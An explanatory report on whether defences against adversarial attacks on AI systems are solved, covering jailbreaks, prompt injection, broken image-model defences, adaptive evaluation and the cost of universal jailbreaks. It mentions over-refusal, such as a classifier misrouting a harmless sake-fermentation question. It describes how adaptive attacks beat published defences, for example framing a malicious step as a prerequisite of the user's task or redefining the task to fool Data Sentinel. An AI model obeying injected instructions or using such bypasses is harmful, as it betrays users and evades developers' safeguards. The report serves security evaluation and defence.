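# Do existing defences make adversarial vulnerability a solved problem for many attack types?

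## What adversarial vulnerability is, and what it would mean to solve it

Adversarial vulnerability is the tendency of AI systems to fail when someone tries to make them fail. A machine-learning system learns from examples, and its builders usually assume that the inputs it gets in use will resemble those examples. Attackers can break that assumption, as spammers did in the early 2000s when they got messages past learned filters by adding innocent words. About a decade later, researchers found that small calculated changes to a picture could fool neural networks, the kind of model behind most of today's AI. Much of the attention has since moved to large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

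In the classic image example, a few well-placed pieces of tape keep a self-driving car's vision system from recognising a stop sign that any human driver would recognise. Sander Schulhoff, who runs HackAPrompt, a public competition in attacking language models, retells the example in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* but knows of no real-world attack of this kind.

The chatbot case comes from The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Four experts at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, and it declined. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them full instructions.

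The taped sign and the prompt that finally worked are both adversarial inputs, meaning inputs that someone designed to make an AI system fail or break its rules. A chatbot that gets a sum wrong when nobody is trying to make it fail has a different problem, which Schulhoff classes as safety or capability. The distinction matters because an error rate averaged over ordinary use is a poor guide to how a system performs under attack, when someone is looking for inputs that cause errors.

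### Attackers and defences

Whether a system is secure depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. The person with the tape can alter a sign but not the car's software, and may get one try. The institute's staff could send thousands of prompts and read every reply. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates attackers by how much of the model they can see. Some have the model's parameters and can calculate how each change of input shifts the output, some see the model's scores for possible answers, and some see only the answers. Anyone can have full access to an open-weight model, because its parameters are free to download, run and alter.

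A static attack is fixed in advance and does not change in response to the defence. An attacker designs or revises an adaptive attack against the particular defence under test. A static attack can look interactive. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, class scripted follow-up questions as static because the script stays the same whatever the model replies.

Testers usually report an attack success rate, which can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals the attacker achieves at least once. These rates can differ widely. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a more than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

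A safeguard is any measure that a developer puts in or around a model to stop misuse. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for suspicious patterns. Many of the filters are classifiers, which flag harmful requests or answers. A classifier can be a separate model or a detector that reads the main model's internal state. Classifiers miss some harmful content and block some harmless requests. Blocking harmless requests is called over-refusal. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

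### Types of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, the US standards agency, sets out the standard taxonomy. It divides attacks on systems that classify or predict into evasion (altered inputs), poisoning and attacks on privacy. For systems that generate text or images, it adds misuse. A slightly finer division, by point of entry and purpose, gives six attack types.

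| Attack type | Where it enters | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | A picture, sound or file that the system has to classify | A wrong classification |
| Jailbreak | The user's own messages to the model | Help that the safeguards should prevent |
| Prompt injection | Web pages, emails or files that the model reads for its user | An action against the user's wishes |
| Poisoning | The training data | A trained model that misbehaves, sometimes only when a chosen trigger appears |
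| Extraction of private data | Queries to the finished model | Information about the people or documents in the training data |
| Extraction of the model | Queries to the finished model | A working copy |

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are easy to confuse, since both use words to turn a language model from its instructions. Nasr and colleagues separate them by whose intentions the attacker defeats. In a jailbreak the user works against the developer. In a prompt injection an outsider works against the user. Schulhoff gives the example of an email assistant that somebody has asked to forward the day's operational messages to a colleague. One of the messages contains hidden instructions to send the mail to a stranger, and the assistant obeys. (Schulhoff draws the boundary differently, and also counts it as injection when a user subverts an application that a developer has built on a model.)

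The two also differ in how hard they are to defend against. A developer can train a model never to help with a nerve agent, but an email assistant must be able to send email, so it has to distinguish when it should from when it shouldn't. Schulhoff has found such assistants much easier to attack than plain chatbots.

### Four senses of "solved"

Calling an attack type solved may mean that a defence has been proved to stop it within stated limits. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within those limits can succeed. The proof might show, for example, that an image's label will not change as long as each pixel changes by less than a set amount. Cryptographers similarly define attackers by their computing power and then consider all of them at once. The guarantee covers only attacks within the limits, so a proof about small changes across the image does not cover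 tape on a stop sign, which changes a few pixels a great deal.

Or the claim may be that the defence is *unbroken*, meaning that capable attackers who know how it works have tried hard to beat it and failed. Security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the attacker knows the design, because designs leak. This kind of success is always provisional, because a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it.

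A third possibility is that attacks exist but require too many resources for the attackers who matter. People judge safes this way, and it is a reasonable standard, but whether a defence meets it depends on who those attackers are. Nasr and colleagues do not count a defence as secure in the cryptographer's sense if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in 24 hours. That much computing might still be out of reach for a lone extremist with a laptop.

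Finally, a defence may be *proof against known attacks*. This is by far the easiest claim to test, since the tester only has to run a list of existing attacks. The claim is weak if the defence blocks only the exact wording of those attacks, and much stronger if it blocks the technique behind them. Developers patch the exact wording of popular jailbreaks, so Timm and colleagues adapted published ones instead of copying them.

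These four can't be ranked from weakest to strongest. A defence certified only within a narrow limit can fall to a well-known attack outside that limit, and a defence that experts break in a month may be more than enough against nearly everyone else.

Prompt sandwiching, a defence against prompt injection, shows how much the senses of "solved" can differ. It repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to remind the model of its task. Nasr and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents do office-style tasks while reading material that contains planted instructions. The benchmark's own static attacks had success rates as low as 1 percent. The researchers then used a program that proposed attacks, scored them against the defended model and improved on the best, and the success rate rose above 95 percent. A typical successful attack presented the malicious step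 as a prerequisite for the user's task, so reminding the model of that task did not help.

Prompt sandwiching withstood known attacks but was broken by others, and nobody has proved it secure. Nasr and colleagues did not set out to measure how much effort an attack takes, but their results give little reason to think the defence makes attacks much harder. People in an online contest found 178 working attacks on it, of the same kinds that work on models without it.

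### Who thinks what

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, makes the most confident claim. In July 2026 it ran the same collection of jailbreaks against leading models from four companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that every weakness found "belongs to a known class of attack" and already has a defence. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but many for the other two models. A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, which FAR.AI sets at 75 percent. It writes, "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." On this view the science is far enough along, but coverage is not. Coverage is the share of attack types, subject areas and available models for which a working defence is in use.

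Part of that claim follows from how FAR.AI built the test, because a collection drawn largely from public techniques will mostly reveal weaknesses to those techniques. The claim that defences exist has better support, since two companies were using them in products that ordinary customers could buy. But FAR.AI did not test adaptive attacks, and Timm and colleagues, who wrote its technical report, say that meeting their standard "does not guarantee a secure model". FAR.AI has good evidence that the best safeguards withstand known attacks, and an estimate of what it would cost to break them with the same methods.

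Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, goes further, though he relies more on an argument than on the test. Gleave has worked on the problem for a decade and long expected attackers to keep the advantage. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he says that defenders now seem to have the advantage in one area, stopping language models from giving detailed help with a harmful project over many exchanges. An attacker who alters an image needs only one wrong label, whereas one who wants help with a weapon needs the model to understand the aim and cooperate at length, while other systems read the conversation and the model's written reasoning. Gleave's testers can usually persuade the model to cooperate, but they find it really hard to stop it from writing in that reasoning the harmful thing it is about to do, where a monitor can catch it.

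That is a case for *too costly*, and Gleave acknowledges its limits. He thinks a persistent expert with resources can still break the best models, given weeks, and that present safeguards are probably not enough against states or rich criminal gangs. He is more pessimistic about dual-use requests, where the same answer helps both attackers and defenders.

Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models at the UK AI Security Institute, asks whether anything has stayed unbroken. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, said that the field is "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries. His team had broken every model it tried. One took more than seven hours, while a model released six months earlier had taken ten minutes, a roughly 40-fold rise that the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also records. Davies credits this progress, much as FAR.AI does, to targeted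 investment by the companies, but he doubts whether it will last. In two years of this work, each advance by the defenders has led his team to build more sophisticated attacks, and he expects real adversaries to do the same.

Davies was speaking in December 2025, before the release of the models that withstood FAR.AI's test, but their release does not seem to have refuted him. According to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, the security vendor Penligent's reading of OpenAI's documentation, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, and OpenAI then blocked the specific ones the institute had reported. This is compatible with FAR.AI's result because FAR.AI ran fixed attacks on the released model, while the institute developed its own against earlier versions.

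Schulhoff criticises companies that sell "guardrails", classifiers that a customer adds to somebody else's model. These companies often sell automated attack tools as well. Schulhoff says the tools always find something, because every current language model has weaknesses, and the vendor then demonstrates the guardrail against a fixed list of prompts that people wrote to beat other systems. In effect, the customer sees evidence that the guardrail stops known attacks and believes it to be unbroken. Test results from Nasr and colleagues, including Schulhoff, support this criticism. They tested four such detectors against adaptive prompt injections, which succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against three and 71 percent of the time against the fourth.

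Some of Schulhoff's other arguments are weaker. He points out that the number of possible prompts has a million zeros, so even a guardrail that catches 99 percent leaves more than anyone could check. But ordinary software also faces endless possible inputs, and engineers have proved some of it correct. The adaptive tests are much better evidence because they show whether attackers can find the failures, which is what matters. Schulhoff also holds that guardrails do not deter attackers, but the paper he co-wrote grants that detectors have some practical value against unsophisticated attacks. His slogan, "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain", means that a programmer who fixes a bug can be nearly sure that it is gone, while someone who retrains a model against an attack cannot.

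Anthropic argues that strong safeguards are enough, even if they are neither proven nor unbroken. In June 2026, an export-control order over a reported jailbreak led the company to withdraw its Fable 5 model. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued at the time, says it suspects that no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance. Anthropic aims instead to keep most jailbreaks narrow, so that each unlocks one specific behaviour, to make universal ones very expensive to find, and to monitor usage closely enough to shut down whatever gets through. In a later proposal for grading jailbreaks, it measures severity partly by what the attacker gains over tools already available. By that measure, a jailbreak that reveals a software flaw is serious if nobody yet knows of the flaw, but has no severity once every scanner can detect it.

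This is probably the most carefully worked-out version of *too costly*, though it comes from a company with a product to sell. Its weak point is the baseline, because if severity depends on what attackers can get elsewhere, the bar drops whenever a less careful developer releases a more capable model. The strategy also affects harmless users. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system classified it as a risky biology question and passed him to a weaker model. A developer can accept such mistakes in biology, where few paying customers ask these questions. They are much harder to accept in programming, where a request for attack code can look a lot like ordinary work.

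## How to test a defence: attacks designed against it

A defence counts as unbroken only to the extent that capable people have tried hard to break it. Tests on ordinary or random inputs show very little. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. Testing it on a million random inputs has less than a 0.1 percent chance of revealing a failure, but an attacker who can work out where the failure lies needs only one input.

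Testing a defence against known attacks is better than testing it on random inputs, but it can still overstate the defence's strength. People tuned each known attack until it worked against some older system, and a new defence can stop it for reasons that have little to do with security. For example, most attacks on image models follow the gradient, a calculation of which small changes to a picture push the model hardest towards a wrong answer. A defence that garbles the gradient will stop these attacks, although just as many pictures would still fool the model. Designers of defences for language models also often use published attacks to build a defence and then test it on similar ones, so a good score may only show that the defence stops attacks like those used to build it.

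### The procedure, in order

The tester first fixes the threat model, making it precise enough that an experiment could disprove the designers' claim. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives a sample claim of 90 percent accuracy against an attacker who has full access and changes no pixel by more than about 3 percent of its range. An attack that succeeds only by making larger changes is useful to know about but doesn't refute the claim. Designers may keep something secret, as cryptographers do with keys, provided that they can easily replace it and attackers can't work it out from the system's outputs. A fresh random number for each input meets this standard, but a fixed number added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can find it by subtraction.

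The tester then confirms that the attack beats the same model without the defence. Nasr and colleagues found that the static attack that comes with the AgentDojo benchmark never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, even with no added defence. Any defence tested on that model with that attack could therefore have shown an attack success rate of zero, even if it did nothing. An adaptive attack succeeded in 75 percent of the test cases.

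The attack also has to target the whole system, including any detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined a detector that caught 98 percent of altered pictures of handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it. They then treated the image model and the detector as one system and searched for pictures that fooled both. The search succeeded every time, with changes to the pictures only about 10 percent larger than before.

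Fitting the attack to the defence takes the most thought, because the tester has to ask why existing attacks fail and what would get around the obstacle. The answer can be simple. Circuit Breakers is a method of training language models to break off harmful answers. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) recounts how two researchers reached a 100 percent success rate against both of its released models after making three changes to an attack that its designers had already tried. (That attack works on the model's internal representation of the text, so it needs more access than a chatbot's users have.)

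The tester then gives the attack more computation until its success rate stops rising. If doubling the number of steps still raises the rate, the test ended too early. Image tests allow a further check. An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace it with a different picture, so the attack should succeed 100 percent of the time. A lower rate means the attack is faulty.

When an attack stops improving, a different method may still beat the defence. Nasr and colleagues gave their automated search up to 800 queries per test case, and it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. The search and human contestants both attacked the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search beat 69 percent of them, and the contestants together beat all 29. Tests of language models therefore need skilled people as well as programs, and Nasr and colleagues advise companies to give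 those people the details of every defence in the system.

Testers also need to check that the system can still do its job, since a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. Of the four prompt-injection detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested, PIGuard held up best. But with PIGuard in place, the share of ordinary office tasks that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed fell from 74 to 39 percent.

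Finally, the tester reports the worst case for each input. Suppose that one attack fools a model on the first 50 of 100 pictures and another fools it on the remaining 50. Each attack succeeds on half the pictures, so a tester who reports only the better attack will say that the model withstands half of all attacks. But an attacker who can try both succeeds on every picture. To get the right figure, the tester takes the result of the most damaging attack for each picture and then averages across pictures.

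Most of these steps appear in a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, who warn against following it mechanically. They expect that some completely ineffective defences would pass every item.

### Broken defences, 2017 to 2020

Researchers learned these rules by breaking one another's defences. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose detecting altered images instead of classifying them correctly. Six did much worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. Against attacks designed against them, five of the ten gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

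In their 2017 paper, Carlini and Wagner included an attacker unaware of the detector only to show how weak some detectors were. They later regretted not saying so, and Carlini and colleagues discourage researchers from citing the paper to justify testing against such an attacker.

By 2018, designers routinely tested defences against strong gradient-following attacks. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed resistance to attackers with full access, but none had a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences worked by making the gradient hard to use. Some included a step that has no gradient, some added randomness, and some ran such a long chain of calculations that the gradient became useless. The researchers got around these obstacles, defeating six of the seven defences completely and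 the other partly.

One of the seven defences resized and padded each picture at random before classifying it. Its designers had called an attack on the full range of random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues built such an attack by averaging over the random choices, and the model's accuracy under attack fell from 32.8 percent to zero.

Another of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaced each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked pictures, and reported 80 percent accuracy under attack. A better attack cut accuracy to 30 percent, lower than adversarial training achieved alone. The designers' own results had already suggested that their full-access attack wasn't working properly, because pictures made to fool a different model cut accuracy further, to 67 percent. An attacker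 with full access to a model should always do at least as well as one without it.

Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims for the other two defences, both forms of adversarial training, but those claims were modest. One model kept about 47 percent accuracy under attack, and the other kept about 15 percent against input changes half as large.

By 2020 nearly all designers ran adaptive attacks on their own defences, as seemed necessary, but this didn't help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to represent different ideas, and broke all of them. Most added no protection. The researchers sent their findings to the designers, who accepted them for twelve of the defences and did not reply about the other.

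The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than those the defences' designers had tried. Many designers had reused an attack that someone else had tailored to an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Others had built attacks so complicated that they failed for reasons unrelated to the defence. It's also hard for people who have spent months making a defence work to then try their best to show that it doesn't.

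### The twelve defences of 2025

Researchers lost much of this discipline when they moved on to language models. Designers went back to testing defences with fixed lists of prompts, or ran general-purpose attack programs with little computing power. Nasr and 13 colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, judged this testing to be worse than it had been for image models a decade earlier. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, they attacked twelve published defences from four families.

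| Family | How it is meant to work | Defences | Share of test cases in which adaptive attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra text marks or repeats the trusted instructions, or steers the model away from harm | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training | The model gets further training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
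| Filtering | A separate classifier screens the text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, about 90% or more for the others |
| Secret knowledge | A hidden check shows whether outside text has taken control of the model | Data Sentinel, MELON | 95% for MELON, every case for Data Sentinel |

Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported rate of 2 percent on AgentDojo, but the adaptive attack reached 96 percent. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspect text, and treats failure as a sign that the model has followed instructions in that text. Its designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the attackers got past it by redefining the model's task without appearing to change the task.

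MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a dummy task, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs. On one model, the automated search beat MELON in 76 percent of cases without information about how the defence worked, and in 95 percent when the attacker had the full design.

There were four kinds of attack. Some followed gradients, which works poorly on text because words can't change by small amounts. Some used reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model improves by trial and reward. Others used the search program that beat Prompt Sandwiching. That program has a language model rewrite the most promising attempts. The rest came from people, more than 500 of whom joined the online contest, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked but didn't know whether it had a defence, and they beat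 every challenge.

The contest also shows that the share of successful submissions is a poor measure of how much effort an attack takes. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1 percent of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4 percent with it. MELON seems to have made that task much harder, though some attacks still succeeded. On a smaller Gemini model, the share rose from 9.3 percent without PromptGuard to 23.8 percent with it, but the detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The scoring rewarded short prompts, so contestants kept resubmitting trimmed versions of prompts that had already worked.

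### Will the next defence break too?

Together, the four studies covered 44 defences, and the attackers broke 42 of them at least partly. A new defence will probably break too if it has no proof, its designers report almost no successful attacks, and they did all the testing themselves. The 2018 sample is especially useful because Athalye and colleagues took every paper at one conference that met their criteria, so they can't have picked only easy targets.

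The 2025 sample is less representative. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which an agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted material, because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen tasks. Such designs work only for some tasks, but they may well withstand attacks in those. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for testing this. *AttriGuard* (2026), which does let the agent react to what it reads, may also withstand attacks. In its designers' own adaptive test, attacks succeeded in under 10 percent of cases, with 200 attempts at each. That is encouraging, but the designers of nearly all the thirteen defences broken in 2020 had run adaptive tests too.

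"Broken" can mean that a defence adds nothing, that it adds less than its designers said, or that someone has set a harder test. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) re-tests several jailbreak defences against attackers who know them. Because this is a harder test, the paper describes its results as "not a correction of the original papers".

An attack's success also depends on the model being defended. Against Spotlighting, the automated search succeeded in 99 percent of cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 47 percent on GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would close most of that gap, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

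The attacker's access also matters. The automated search could make hundreds of attempts without losing an account, and when it was tested against a detector, it received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A company can withhold the score and ban the account. Breaking a defence with generous access doesn't show that an outsider could do it, as *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out about image defences that attackers with full access had broken. The contest partly answers this objection, since its participants saw no detector scores and didn't know what they were facing. But they too could keep trying, and they could read the agent's reasoning.

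These limits make the study weaker evidence about the layered safeguards that large AI companies run. It does support Schulhoff's warning about guardrails that customers add themselves, since one of the detectors, Model Armor, is a commercial Google product. It provides less evidence about layers, but the researchers did test each detector in front of MetaSecAlign, which is itself a defence. The search still succeeded in 64 to 95 percent of cases, compared with 96 percent for MetaSecAlign alone. The best combination, with PIGuard, also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 73 to 38 percent.

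*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that combinations of weak image defences were also not much stronger than their parts, partly because an input that fools one defence often fools another. So stacking weak defences doesn't seem to work. Attacks on complete commercial systems are better evidence about whether stacking strong ones does. The UK AI Security Institute's testers have broken such systems, though doing so has taken increasing effort.

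### The dispute over evaluation

Some researchers doubt that chatbots can be tested as rigorously as image models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare the two in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. For image models, a wrong label counts as a successful attack, the rules limit how much each pixel can change, and a program can use gradients to search for the worst case. Even so, the problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. For chatbots, nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, the attacker can type anything, and the best attacks often rely on human ingenuity that no program can yet replace.

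It is also hard to measure whether an attack succeeded. Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and many such judges count anything short of a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is useless. A strong attack may fool the judge as well as the model, so that the tester records the attack as a failure. A defence that used the same judge as a filter would get a perfect score by definition. Human judges don't fully solve this, because a non-expert can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so another team may be unable to repeat a test.

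Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, largely accept this diagnosis. They add that the old check of running an attack with an unlimited budget no longer works. If an unlimited attack on an image model fails, the test is faulty. Automated attacks on language models often fail even with no limits and no defence, so a tester can learn very little from a failure.

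They propose studying smaller problems that researchers can measure. They would test one kind of harm at a time, because a combined score mixes weaknesses with differences in policy. For instance, some benchmarks count copying protected text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. They would also work more on open models, which other teams can examine, and use shared leaderboards to make results comparable.

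This would probably make it easier to tell whether defences are improving, but the results would be less relevant. A result on one harm and one open model is weak evidence about a commercial chatbot with several layers of protection. A leaderboard that runs the same attacks for long enough also turns into another list of known attacks. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), after the 2019 checklist image researchers widely adopted AutoAttack, an automatic suite of four varied attacks with fixed settings. This made results much easier to compare. But Tramèr and colleagues insisted in the same period that no automatic procedure could replace an attack fitted by hand, and the thirteen defences they broke had needed several different strategies.

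Later measurements support the complaint about comparability. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 272 studies and ran 20 jailbreak methods against 11 models and nine defences, with three automated judges. Some models looked safe only because they failed to carry out disguised requests, so a more capable model might have complied. One judge gave different verdicts on identical answers depending on how the researchers described the harmful behaviour. Some defences turned a safe answer into a harmful one. A success rate quoted without the model, the settings and the judge therefore means rather little, and rates from different papers are seldom comparable.

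There has also been progress towards a standard test. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) developed an automated jailbreak method that needs only a model's replies. It did considerably better than earlier methods against Circuit Breakers combined with a detector, though it was not tailored to either. AI agents can now devise strong attacks too. The agents in *Claudini* (2026) produced attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 earlier ones, and the paper proposes this kind of automated attack as the minimum test for any new defence.

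## How to measure what a successful attack costs

Few defences come with a proof of robustness, and attackers have broken most of the others, so whether a defence is good enough usually depends on how hard it is to break. Testers measure this in attempts, hours of expert work or money, and a model can look strong on one measure and weak on another.

### Success after repeated attempts

To measure success after k tries, a tester lets the attacker try each goal k times and calculates the share of goals on which at least one try works. If every try had the same independent chance p of working, the expected share would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, but real results seldom follow that formula.

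In a widely repeated set of results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. The technology news site VentureBeat mistakenly presented these as results from a coding test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* correctly traces them to a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. Anthropic's system card, which reports the model's safety tests, describes this benchmark as a test of agents that use tools. The coding test in the same card produced much lower rates when the model reasoned at length before acting, 0.3 percent with one attempt and 10.0 percent with 200.

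If each attempt independently had a 4.7 percent chance of success, 38 percent of attacks would succeed within ten attempts and 99 percent within a hundred. The measured rate is only a little lower after ten attempts but 36 percentage points lower after a hundred, probably because some goals are much harder than others. If 63 percent of the goals had a 7.5 percent chance of success per attempt and the rest had none, the success rate would be 4.7 percent after one attempt, 34 percent after ten and 63 percent after a hundred, almost exactly as measured. Attacks on the easier goals mostly succeed early, so most of the later attempts are on the harder ones.

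This doesn't prove that the other 37 percent of goals are safe, because the curve doesn't show what happens beyond the last point measured. If each attempt at one of those goals had a one in 10,000 chance of success, the figures up to a hundred attempts would look almost the same, but an attacker who made 10,000 attempts at each goal would succeed on most of them.

How quickly the success rate rises with more attempts also depends on how attackers choose them. Ten rewordings of one idea tend to fail together, so they raise it slowly. It should rise faster if the attacker learns from each failure. Gray Swan built its benchmark from public contest attacks that had worked on several models, so nobody had revised them against Opus 4.5. For the coding test, Anthropic used Shade, an adaptive attack system from the same company. Even with Shade, the success rate after 200 attempts was far below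 what independent attempts would give.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, tool use | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, tool use | 4.7% | 63.0% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, long reasoning | 0.3% | 10.0% after 200 | 45% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, standard | 0.7% | 17.5% after 200 | 75% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |

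The last row comes from VentureBeat's account of the Opus 4.6 system card, published in February 2026. Additional safeguards cut the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 percent. In coding, the model withstood all 200 attempts without the additional safeguards, so a single figure for "prompt injection" can hide a large difference between uses.

Some of these tests are also very small. In Anthropic's computer-use test of an older model, Sonnet 4.5, attacks succeeded within 200 attempts in 85.7 percent of scenarios without added safeguards and 92.9 percent with them. The safeguards are unlikely to have helped the attacker. Every 200-attempt figure for this test is a multiple of one fourteenth, so there were probably only 14 scenarios, and the two results differ by one scenario.

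Newer models resist attacks better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the attack success rate after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5, and no attack worked in 129 browser scenarios. Those results don't show how often attacks would succeed after a hundred attempts. When VentureBeat compared four developers' documents in 2026, only Anthropic showed how the success rate of prompt injection rose with the number of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score.

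The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the threat. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can keep trying until the developer closes the account, so the success rate after hundreds of attempts matters most. Someone who plants instructions on a public web page may get only one try at each agent that reads it, but thousands of agents may read it, so even a low success rate per attempt could produce many victims.

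### Expert hours

Counting attempts gives a careless message the same weight as one that took a week to devise, which can hide how much attackers differ. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8 percent of those messages broke a model, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. That is more than 1,200 messages per person on average, enough for almost everyone to succeed if every message had the same chance of working. Only 1,179 people broke a model. Some of the others may have given up after a few messages, but differences in skill probably explain part of the gap.

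Timing skilled people until their first successful attack takes account of skill. The UK AI Security Institute used this method and found that the time needed had grown from minutes to hours. The time also depends on the subject. Davies reports five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

The hours an attack takes depend heavily on who carries it out. A team that has attacked models for years starts with methods and programs that took months to develop, and the measured hours don't include those months. A beginner might need far longer or never succeed, while someone who gets the finished method from the team needs only minutes.

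A single timing is also weak evidence of how long an attack takes on average. If successes arrive at random at a steady rate and one team succeeds after seven hours, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average time runs from about two hours to about 275. This is only a rough approximation because real experts learn as they go, but it shows why testers should time several teams before they compare two models. As AI agents take over more of the search for attacks, expert hours will probably matter less and computing bills will matter more.

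### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard of July 2026 compares models by how much money an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues began with 67 building blocks for attacks, most adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own. The rest strengthen the attack (21), change the form of the content (17) or send a scripted follow-up after the model's first answer (6).

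The blocks fit together in more than 100 million valid ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random. An experienced tester built another 500 from blocks that tend to work, without tailoring the combinations to any particular model.

The testers used 360 harmful goals, 72 for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half ask for technical details that have little use except to cause harm, and the others are less technical but openly harmful. The testers first put each request to the models ten times without a jailbreak, and all four models refused nearly all of the requests. Claude Fable 5 complied with none of the 360, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one each, and Grok 4.5 with 15.

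Trying every combination on every goal would have taken more than two million requests to the four models. FAR.AI screened the combinations instead, separately for each model and domain:

1. Each combination was tried on eight goals in the domain and had to work on at least four.
2. The survivors faced 24 new goals and had to work on at least half.
3. Those still left faced all 72 goals. A combination that worked on at least 75 percent, or 54 goals, counted as a universal jailbreak.

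| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Expertise made a bigger difference than the counts show, because the expert made only half as many combinations. Against Grok, 6.3 percent of the random combinations and 77 percent of the expert's were universal in at least one domain. Against Gemini, the shares were 1.8 and 46 percent. But the expert doesn't seem to have found new kinds of weakness, since both sets of attacks did best against the same models in the same domains.

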